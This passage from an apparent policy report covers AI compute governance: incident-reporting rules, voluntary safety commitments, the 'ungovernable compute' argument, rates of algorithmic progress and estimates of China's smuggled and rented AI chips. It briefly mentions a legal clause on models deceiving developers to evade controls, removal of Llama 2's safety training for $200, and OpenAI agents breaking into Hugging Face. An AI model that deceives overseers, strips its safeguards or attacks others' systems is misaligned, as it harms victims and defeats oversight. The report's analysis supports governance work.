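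Reporting duties may not have helped much. Under California's definition, a critical safety incident must involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. An attack that physically hurt nobody could probably qualify only under the deception rule, and OpenAI's lawyers could dispute whether it met several of that rule's conditions.

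The EU's duty to report incidents has a similar weakness. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* discusses two other OpenAI incidents. OpenAI didn't report a May incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software code, and hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks this may be partly because the scope of the duty is unclear. A level 2 duty therefore makes somebody responsible for telling the authorities, but they may still hear about an incident from the victim.

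### Whether voluntary commitments count

The case for counting voluntary commitments is that laws have often followed them and required much the same things. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already claimed to follow. If level 1 does not count, the compute of a company that was already publishing a good safety framework became governed on 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, even though the company might not have changed anything it did.

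Voluntary arrangements can also go further than the law. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). California law doesn't require these companies to give government experts access to a model before release.

The case against counting voluntary commitments as oversight is that a company can drop a promise when it becomes expensive, which is when the promise matters. Companies also choose whether to sign, so the least careful may never sign. California's legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, but that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which prefers transparency rules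 to more prescriptive ones, still recommends making transparency mandatory because this holds developers to their safety commitments.

The law doesn't separate the two as neatly as the scale does. Under SB 53, a large developer faces a penalty if it fails to follow its own framework, which makes the promises in it enforceable. But the developer can weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around laws of this kind, so much of level 2 oversight will consist of enforcing rules that companies wrote for themselves.

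Voluntary commitments should be recorded but not counted as governed compute in a headline figure, because nobody can enforce them. Excluding them probably makes little difference for the companies that signed the White House accord. All of them except Nvidia train leading models and are very likely already large frontier developers under California law, so they are at level 2 without the accord. The result depends far more on whether all of Google's chips are counted or only DeepMind's share.

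## What "ungovernable compute" means, and the argument about it

Ungovernable compute is computing power that compute-based rules can't reliably reach, or shouldn't reach, mainly because it is small in scale or built for consumers, such as a gaming PC. The term comes from the conclusion of a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues on how governments could use chips to oversee AI. They use it for the computing power that this oversight would leave out, but they put "ungovernable" in quotation marks and don't define it there.

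### The argument in four steps

The passage is only a few sentences long, but it contains a complete argument:

1. Compute rules should cover only large-scale AI chips, to protect privacy and leave ordinary computing alone.
2. The compute needed to reach a given AI capability falls every year.
3. Some risky capabilities will therefore come within reach of compute that the rules leave out.
4. Society should therefore use governable compute early, while it is still far more powerful, to build defences.

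The exemption in step 1 is deliberate. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield write in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024) that "some things are better ungoverned". People work, bank and talk to their doctors on computers, so a government that monitored all computing would learn a great deal about their private lives. Sastry and colleagues also worry about the economic cost of making people ask permission to compute, and about the power a monitoring system would give whoever ran it.

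The exemption covers nearly all the world's chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. They also estimate that renting enough compute for 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in President Biden's executive order, would have cost at least $100 million in early 2024. This understates the cost, because the calculation uses GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ operations instead. At the same rental price and utilisation, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $520 million, far beyond a hobbyist's budget.

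Step 3 was already partly true when the paper came out. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Biden's order had a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained on biological sequences, because such models might help someone design a weapon. Modifying a model whose weights are published can also take little compute. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200.

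The paper says least about step 4. It proposes using governable compute for protection at the start of its chapter on risks and again in the conclusion, but doesn't include the idea among the chapter's five guardrails.

### Ungoverned, hidden and foreign compute

Most compute that escapes oversight could still be governed, so it isn't "ungovernable". If no law covers a data centre, its compute is ungoverned, but a legislature could change that next year. If the authorities don't know about a data centre because its chips were smuggled or never declared, they have to find it before they can oversee it. A Chinese data centre may be beyond the reach of American law, but the Chinese government can inspect it and shut it down.

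Four examples show where the line falls. The times below assume 40% utilisation and the H100's peak speed at 16-bit precision. The gaming PC's speed (a tenth of an H100's) and the sizes of the cluster and the secret facility are illustrative assumptions.

| | Time to perform 10²³ FLOP | Time to perform 10²⁵ FLOP | Is it ungovernable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming PC | 80 years | 8,000 years | Yes |
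| University cluster of 100 H100s | 29 days | 8 years | By choice |
| Start-up with 500 H100s | 6 days | 19 months | Depends on the rule |
| State's secret facility with 50,000 H100s | 84 minutes | 6 days | No, it is hidden |

Gaming PCs meet both halves of the definition. There are too many to track, and tracking them would mean watching what people do at home.

The university cluster meets only one. Its data-centre chips are in a known building, and the university presumably has a record of the purchase. A government could easily make the university report the cluster, but Sastry and colleagues would rather leave it alone because no university lab trains models near the scale they worry about.

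The start-up is the hardest to classify. Its 500 chips fill about seven standard racks and would have cost $17 million at the H100's launch price, so they are hardly consumer equipment, but they fall far below any threshold that governments have seriously considered. The cluster threshold in Biden's order is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. In an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, *On the compute governance era and what has to come after*, Lennart Heim suggested a registry of everyone with more than 5,000 chips. The start-up would be exempt from both, but in under a week it could do as much computation as AlphaFold 2 needed. A rule about biological models could therefore reasonably cover the start-up even if a rule about the most capable general-purpose models did not.

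The secret facility is the kind of large site that compute rules are for, so it isn't ungovernable in the 2024 paper's sense. Its power supply and cooling might reveal it. Other governments may have no legal authority over it, but a treaty could provide some. Calling the facility ungovernable would suggest that there is no point in trying to govern it.

The university's and the start-up's chips count towards the world total of AI compute, so they lower the governed share if no duty applies to them. The gaming PC isn't counted in that total. If every AI chip in every data centre were under oversight, the governed share would therefore be 100%, even though gaming PCs would still be ungoverned.

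### How quickly the need for compute falls

At 40% utilisation, a single H100 would need about 800 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and about 8 years to perform 10²³ FLOP. So if better methods cut the compute needed for some capability from 10²⁵ to 10²³ FLOP, 100 H100s could supply it in about a month.

The time until that happens depends on the annual rate of improvement:

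years until a hundredfold fall = log 100 ÷ log (annual improvement factor)

At 3 times a year, the answer is 4.2 years. At 6 times a year, it is 2.6.

The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 analysis of language models from 2012 to 2023 by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reached about the same figure by tracking the falling price of running open models at a given level of performance and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a similar guess of about 4 times a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

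More recent estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the rate at 6 times a year. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), a researcher at MIRI, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, found 16 to 60 times a year in models from 2023 to 2025, depending on how he averaged the results. He forecast 20 times for the following year. Ho's own best guess had risen to 10 times a year by February 2026, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, though he held that estimate loosely.

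| Estimate | Annual improvement | Range | Years until a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and others, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | 4.2 |
| *The Price of Progress*, 2025 | 3 times | not given | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 1 to 50 | 2.6 |
| MIRI, 2025 | 20 times | 2 to 200 | 1.5 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 2.0 |

The ranges are so wide that the central figures support few firm conclusions. Under Ho's 2026 range, a hundredfold fall could take anywhere from 14 months to more than six and a half years.

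### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. The 2024 analysis covered only pre-training, while the MIRI estimate includes the later stages of training, where developers have recently made large gains. The MIRI estimate also measures "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls. This is more relevant here because the worry about ungovernable compute is that small users will repeat what large developers have done.

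But catch-up progress includes gains from distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. A rate that includes such cases is better evidence of how fast people can imitate an existing model than of whether they could have built it on their own.

The data are also thin. One method is to choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a trend line to them, but there are often only a handful of models. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models would give a 5¹²-fold improvement a year, or more than 200 million-fold.

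The 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues avoids this problem but depends on an assumption that is hard to check. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and assumed that

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods used to build the model. They found that b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models and that k was 0.168. The compute needed therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

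The value of k comes from just three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a rate of 4 times a year, while using only the Llama 3.1 family gives 20 times a year, a fivefold difference. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

Benchmarks may also exaggerate progress, because developers tune their models to do well on them. Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of the fast estimates.

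### Small computers may gain less

All these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If this assumption is wrong, step 2 of the argument is weaker for the hardware it is about.

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed improvements one at a time from very small language models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that others they didn't test would add less than another factor of ten. That puts the total gain for small models at under 100 times, compared with the 22,000 times that the 2024 analysis had implied between 2012 and 2023.

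They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They estimate that the move to transformers and a later rebalancing of model size and training data account for 88% (measured on a logarithmic scale) of the gains they could explain at 2023 levels of compute. Both changes help large training runs more than small ones.

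This would mean that much of the measured "progress" depends on having more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, which the gaming PC above could do in about seven hours, efficiency doubled only about every 13 months. At that rate, a hundredfold fall in the compute needed takes about seven years. Even this slower improvement came almost entirely from the switch to transformers, which has already happened.

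The result is still shaky. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated to 10²³, a factor of 100,000. They also didn't test better training data, which Ho suspects caused most of the recent gains. Better data may well help a small model as much as a large one. "Several times a year" is probably right for an organisation with a few hundred data-centre chips, but the true rate could be a lot lower for someone training a model from scratch on a home computer.

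### Gaming PCs and decentralised training

A single gaming PC is impractical for training a large model, but there are many of them. In decentralised training, machines in different places work on one model and exchange results over a network. On the assumptions above, 100,000 gaming PCs could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days if they lost no time communicating.

Training a model on scattered gaming GPUs would be much slower than in a data centre, because home internet connections are far slower than the links between a data centre's chips. Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024 that training on large numbers of these GPUs was technically infeasible, though possible in principle. They expected methods that need less communication to make it easier, and thought a determined group might accept the loss of speed. Their judgement that it was infeasible is nearly three years old, so it is weak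 evidence about what is possible now. They also thought that decentralised training of a capable model would still take enormous resources, and organising 100,000 PCs would be hard to do discreetly.

When a run is split between several professional data centres, the hardware remains governable because it consists of AI chips with known buyers. But a rule applied to each building separately could miss a large run, so regulators would do better to add up the chips one user has at all its sites.

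The stock of consumer computing power is harder to estimate than the stock of AI chips, because Epoch AI's totals cover only dedicated AI hardware. About 52 of the 2024 iPad Pro's AI processors match the rated 8-bit speed of one H100, so the 20 million H100e that vendors had sold by the end of 2025 equal roughly a billion iPads. Consumer devices could therefore add up to a substantial amount of theoretical compute, but very little of it could work together on one model, so adding it to the world total would be misleading. A proper estimate would have to count gaming cards by type and age, and then determine how many have enough memory to run a useful model.

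For most purposes, running models on consumer hardware is the more pressing issue. It doesn't require linking machines together, and Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that one version of the image generator Stable Diffusion already ran on a phone, though slowly.

### Large developers also become more efficient

The obvious reply to the argument is that efficiency helps everybody. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe an access effect, in which a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. They also describe a performance effect, in which a given budget buys better performance each year, including for those with the largest budgets.

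In their example, a large developer is the first to reach "Capability X". Some time later a medium-sized company can afford it, and eventually an individual can too. By then the large developer has developed something better. New dangers should therefore mostly appear first in the models of a few large developers, where regulators can look for them.

The leading developers have also been raising their budgets. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent close to $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Large developers also keep their best methods secret, which slows everyone else down.

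This is a good reason not to fear that home computers will soon produce the world's most capable AI. It doesn't address step 3, which is about absolute capability. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is no less dangerous because a company like Google has a more capable one.

Large compute users' lead over small ones can also shrink. Pilz and colleagues point out that performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a hundred times more compute would barely improve accuracy. If a dangerous task has a similar ceiling, small users will eventually do it as well as anyone.

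The leaders' advantage does provide time. Suppose a developer first reaches some capability with 10²⁶ FLOP. Another organisation that can use only 10²⁴ is a factor of 100 behind, a gap that closes in 4.2 years with threefold improvement a year or 2 years with tenfold. The gaming PC can perform about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year, so it is a factor of 80,000 behind. It would catch up in about ten years at the slower rate and five at the faster one, or somewhat sooner as gaming hardware improves. The 80,000 Hours interview contains a similar estimate of "a decade or two" before home computers could do what then required a supercomputer.

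All of this assumes that people have to train the model themselves. If the developer publishes the weights, or someone steals them, the delay falls to almost nothing.

A fixed threshold also becomes less effective during that time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 and would need only about 1,000 in 2024 if the number required fell to a third each year. A registry that started at 5,000 chips would have caught the first developer but missed the second. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would cover more small companies and universities, and eventually people at home. Sastry and colleagues don't claim to resolve this conflict between steps 1 and 2. They suggest reviewing thresholds at least once a year, and they describe compute rules as a way to influence when a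 capability spreads, since the rules probably can't prevent it from spreading.

### One copy or a million

Although a capable model can run on a gaming PC, running a million copies takes a data centre, whose owner can be identified and regulated. Pilz and colleagues mention this as an advantage for defenders, who could run more copies, or faster ones, even if the attackers' model were just as good.

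How reassuring this is depends on the threat. Searching a country's software for weaknesses or sending personal messages to millions of voters takes a lot of inference, so a user with little compute would be at a real disadvantage. Other harms need so little compute that limits on scale would do almost nothing to prevent them. Sastry and colleagues note that a handful of runs is enough to use a protein-folding model, and they imagine a successor that could identify new pathogens with similarly little compute.

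### Whether defence can keep up

Step 4 relies on governments and large companies using their head start to build defences. Cybersecurity is the most promising case. A developer with the best model can search for flaws in widely used software and repair them before others find them with weaker models. Governments could help by giving defensive projects cheap access to compute. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues list defence against AI misuse among the kinds of research that governments might subsidise in this way.

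In biology, the attacker may have a lasting advantage. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a worse one. A cure also has to go through trials and reach patients, and more compute does little to speed that up. They cite earlier research which found that the balance between attack and defence varies greatly across military technologies, and that missiles, for example, probably favour the attacker. They want governments to act before such capabilities spread, if necessary by restricting access to them. This would be much more intrusive than building defences, and it would have to start while the capability still required a large data centre.

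Heim's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, imagined a permanent defence made up of "sentinel AIs" that watch the internet and step in, too fast for any person to follow, when someone starts to do something dangerous. Both thought this might be the best available option but found it more frightening than reassuring. Heim was somewhat more hopeful about the number of attackers, because most people don't want to do terrible things even when they have the means.

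The argument also assumes that the people who hold governable compute will use it well. None of the laws in the previous section requires a company to spend any of its compute on protecting others. And the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, a large developer with legal duties and some of the best models in the world. For now, the owners of governable compute need to defend the public against their own systems as well as against attacks run from gaming PCs.

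## Chips that public estimates miss or assign to the wrong owner

Public estimates of who holds AI chips are least reliable where the owners have a reason not to disclose them, and they differ most for China. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies held about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to a press report quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. That is a little under 6% of the world's 20 million. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated about 2.8 million, or 14%, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026).

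Both figures could be right, because they measure different things. Epoch AI counted the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that customers in mainland China had bought openly. ChinaTalk tried to count all the compute that Chinese companies could use, including smuggled chips and chips in other countries.

### Where the extra 1.7 million H100e come from

Aqib Zakaria made this estimate for ChinaTalk by adding up legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and chips rented abroad. The table separates Huawei from the other Chinese chip makers because Epoch AI counted only Huawei.

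| Source of compute | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | In Epoch AI's 1.16 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Yes |
| Huawei chips | 701,000 | 560,000–1.1 million for all Chinese-made chips | Yes |
| Other Chinese-made chips | 204,000 | included above | No |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million | No |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | No |
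| **Total** | **about 2.84 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** | |

Legal imports and Huawei's chips add up to 1.16 million H100e, the same as Epoch AI's total. This doesn't confirm Epoch's figure, because Zakaria took most of those numbers from Epoch. The two estimates differ by the other 1.68 million H100e. Rented chips, which Chinese companies use but don't own, make up about 61% of that gap, smuggled chips 27%, and chips from smaller Chinese makers 12%.

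The legal imports are the most certain part, since Nvidia and AMD report their sales. But the H100e scale may undervalue the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls. Chinese customers bought nearly 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e because each has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of an H200. The H20 has plenty of memory bandwidth, however, and Zakaria thinks it may be better than an H100 at inference. If each H20 counted as one H100, China's legal imports would be worth about 1.7 million H100e instead of 460,000. That figure would be far too high for training, but it shows how much the estimate depends on what the chips are used for.

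Estimates for Chinese-made chips may instead be too high. Zakaria isn't sure that the chips perform as well as their specifications suggest, and the estimates for the smaller companies depend on rough conversions. Alibaba's chip division is the largest of these, with about 470,000 chips (70,500 H100e). Even a large error in the estimates for Chinese-made chips would hardly change the world total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

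### An estimate from the demand side

A day after Zakaria's article, ChinaTalk published a companion piece by Nick Corvino, *A Demand-Side Analysis*, which reached 2.8 million by a different method. Corvino estimated how much work China's AI services do, then how many chips that work would require. He and Zakaria compared their results only after both had finished.

Corvino estimated inference at 237,000 H100e running continuously. Business customers were the largest category, at about 50,000, which he based on 40% of American demand. Some 300 million casual users, who occasionally ask for a translation or use an AI filter, need only about 1,000 H100e in total.

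For training, he started from the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. He raised this by half, because Chinese developers have reasons to understate their compute, and then estimated how many runs other companies and state institutions carry out. The total was 298 million H100e-hours a year. He assumed that training chips work for about four months a year at 80% utilisation, or 2,336 hours each. The calculation is then

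chips for inference = 237,000 ÷ 55% ≈ 431,000 H100e

chips for training = 298 million ÷ 2,336 ≈ 128,000 H100e

China's total stock = about 558,000 ÷ 20% ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The 55% allows for chips that wait for requests, for example at night. The 20% is supposed to allow for everything else, including chips in transit, clusters that technicians are still setting up and capacity held in reserve.

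That last step turns 558,000 into 2.8 million, and it rests on conversations and common assumptions rather than measurement. Corvino's plausible range for the percentage is 10% to 30%, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. A match at 2.8 million is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if the range were narrow.

The calculation may also count idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all China's chips that are doing anything at a given moment. But the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle at that moment. Applying 20% only to the chips at work gives a much lower answer. Inference uses 237,000 H100e continuously and training uses about 34,000 on average over the year, so the total stock would be

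271,000 ÷ 20% ≈ 1.4 million H100e

The original answer makes sense only if 20% is the share of chips in service at all. Four-fifths of China's chips would then be out of service, which seems like a lot even for a country that is buying quickly.

It also isn't clear that the two estimates should agree. Corvino describes his total as the chips China has bought and installed, while more than a third of Zakaria's total is rented. Without the rented chips, the supply estimate is only 1.8 million.

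A reader commenting on Zakaria's article cites a speech in which a Chinese government official put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop here is 10¹⁵ operations per second). This equals about 1.6 million H100e if the official meant 16-bit operations, fairly close to Zakaria's 1.8 million for chips inside China, but only 0.8 million if the official meant 8-bit operations.

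The agreement between the two ChinaTalk estimates is mild evidence that the order of magnitude is right, and Zakaria claims no more than that. It makes a total of 300,000 or 20 million look very unlikely, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 1.5 million and 4 million. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* later gave the result as 2.5 to 2.8 million, a far narrower range than either method can support.

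### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

To estimate smuggling, researchers start from cases that journalists or prosecutors have uncovered and try to work out how many others there were. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the first of the main estimates. Its *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) says that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips may have entered China illegally in 2024. Researchers built the later models on CNAS's work.

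The most detailed is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). It estimates the same quantity twice, first from chips that disappeared from legitimate supply chains and then from chips on sale in China, since a smuggled chip normally has to pass through both stages.

To estimate how many chips disappeared, the researchers built a database of public allegations from 2024 and 2025, covering about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly 90% of this. In one, US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The researchers lowered the total because courts haven't yet tested many of these allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China,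 then raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

The estimate of total smuggling depends most on the detection rate, the share of smuggled chips that investigators have found. Suppose 150,000 H100e of the alleged diversion did reach China. If investigators had found 80% of all smuggling, the true total would be about 190,000 H100e. At 25%, Epoch's central guess, it would be 600,000, and at 10% it would be 1.5 million. There is little direct evidence for any of these rates. Epoch drew partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which seem like reasonable but not close comparisons.

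The estimate based on sales inside China multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sold, using press investigations for both figures, and added an allowance for buyers who avoid the open market. Its median was about 700,000 H100e, compared with 530,000 for the estimate based on diverted chips. Combining the two estimates gave about 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

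Epoch AI also restated the earlier estimates so that readers could compare them:

| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% range) | H100e (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

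Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's estimates differ more in H100e than in number of chips because Epoch assumed that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which are faster. The estimates aren't independent, since Epoch's and ChinaTalk's models both use parts of the earlier CNAS model. They are also sensitive to single events. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro case became public.

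CSET has used a figure of "over 450,000" smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, attributes it only to "one estimate", but the most likely source is Epoch AI's median of 466,000. ChinaTalk's 452,000 is closer, but it is measured in H100e rather than chips, and Jacob Feldgoise, the CSET researcher Tavenner interviewed, mentions the Epoch AI and CNAS models but not ChinaTalk's. Whatever its source, the figure is the middle of a very wide range. Feldgoise says nobody knows whether 50% or 90% of the smuggling remains hidden.

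C4ADS, a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual transactions in Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records. Its report, *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. The report also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through other Asian countries on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

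At about $30,000 a chip, the price the universities paid, $13.4 million would buy roughly 450 chips, about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate. Kondi is right that her findings almost certainly understate the trade, but the size of the gap can't be calculated from them. They are useful because they rest on specific records that other researchers can check.

Kondi also reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, and that people with possible ties to China may ultimately own it. Adding that amount to the smuggling total would be a mistake, because most of the chips were apparently still in Megaspeed's data centres when Nvidia checked, and Chinese customers could have rented them without anyone moving them.

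### What Chinese companies rent abroad

Renting has generally been legal. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese companies probably rent inside the United States too, but there is much less information about this. Carnegie thinks they prefer other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily on its own territory.

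In March 2026, ByteDance was planning to use a cluster of 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia, according to *ByteDance's $2.5 billion Malaysia play exposes the limits of AI export controls* (2026). Aolani Cloud would own and operate the cluster, which would provide about 91,000 H100e of compute. A count by owner would assign that compute to Aolani, which Epoch AI would put in its "Other" group. A count by user would assign it to ByteDance, and a count by location would assign it to Malaysia.

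Nobody has published a total for such rentals. Zakaria asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their compute served Chinese firms, and none told him. His estimate, which he calls "the mother of all uncertainties", is just over 1 million H100e. It combines reported clusters, guesses about other regions and a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and about 9 million H100e. For the upper limit, King started with the 20 million H100e that vendors had sold by the end of 2025. She subtracted sales to China and to companies that don't rent out compute, which left about 16 million, then subtracted the compute that American frontier developers use and some of the "Other" group, which left about 9 million. Chinese companies would have had to rent practically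 all of the available compute to reach that limit. The lower limit comes from reported deals, and King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower limit.

ChinaTalk's estimate of 1 million and King's estimate of 670,000 are fairly close, but both rely on the same kind of press reports. If reporters have missed most of the rentals, both are too low.

Carnegie's account suggests that rented compute can be useful for large training runs. This is more convincing than Zakaria's doubt, which is based on the delay between China and a distant data centre. In training, the delay that matters most is between the chips working together on a model, and these can all be in the same building in Malaysia. The developer in Beijing only has to send data and instructions and collect the result.

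All these estimates describe the period before the new US rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese companies may now rent less, or rent less openly.

### Renting chips is different from supplying a model

Chinese models also run on a lot of American-owned hardware that no Chinese company rents. Many of China's best models have open weights, so an American cloud company can download one and sell access to it. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen, 2026) reports that at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model.

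If Amazon uses 1,000 H100s to serve a DeepSeek model, those chips shouldn't count as Chinese compute. Amazon decides how many chips to use, can replace the model at any time, and can turn customers away. DeepSeek can't use the chips to train its next model. If DeepSeek rented the chips instead, it could make those decisions and train on them, so they should count as DeepSeek's compute.

Bresnick and his co-authors argue that American infrastructure helps Chinese models spread, which increases China's influence and earns its developers money. That may well be true, but it concerns the market share of Chinese models. Adding these chips to the 2.8 million would confuse the popularity of a country's models with the amount of compute its companies control.

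Some contracts will fall between the two. For example, a Chinese developer could pay an American company to run its model for customers, without renting particular machines. The new US rule also covers data-centre customers that train or provide models for companies based in China, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In a count of compute, it makes sense to treat the American company as the user unless the Chinese company can decide what the chips do.

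### How to record each kind of chip

Epoch AI counts Nvidia chips when Nvidia sells them, so its world total already includes chips that are later smuggled into China. The buyer is usually a company that Epoch doesn't list separately, which puts the chips in the "Other" group. When researchers learn that chips went to China, they should move them to the Chinese row without changing the world total. Epoch AI added smuggled Nvidia chips to its ownership data on 30 April 2026.

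| Chip | World total | Owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chip smuggled into China | No change | Moves from "Other" to China | Chinese company |
| Chip in Malaysia that a Chinese developer rents | No change | No change | Chinese developer |
| Chip from a small Chinese chip maker | Goes up | China | Chinese company |
| Amazon's chip serving a DeepSeek model | No change | No change | Amazon |

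Applying these rules to the median estimates gives China's share at the end of 2025:

| What the count includes | China's compute (million H100e) | World total (million H100e) | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought openly | 1.16 | 20.0 | 5.8% |
| Also smuggled chips | 1.82 | 20.0 | 9.1% |
| Also other Chinese-made chips | 2.02 | 20.2 | 10.0% |
| Also chips rented abroad | 3.05 | 20.2 | 15.1% |

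The total is higher than ChinaTalk's because it uses Epoch AI's larger estimate for smuggling. The last row measures use, and the others measure ownership. With King's lower figure for rentals, the last share would be about 13%. The 10% matches Epoch AI's count from customs records, though perhaps partly by luck.

Adding figures from different columns can count the same chips twice. If ByteDance rents a cluster from Oracle, for example, the chips are in both Oracle's ownership total and ChinaTalk's total for China, so they are part of both the American hyperscalers' 71% and ChinaTalk's 14%. A similar problem can arise when a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary buys chips and keeps them abroad. Epoch AI's Chinese group covers mainland customers, so those chips may be in "Other" even though a Chinese company owns them.

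Smuggling a chip into China can also change its level in a calculation of governed compute. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal within China. A chip that the US government has lost track of could therefore be running a public chatbot there, which would put the chip at level 4.

### The H200 chips in Hong Kong

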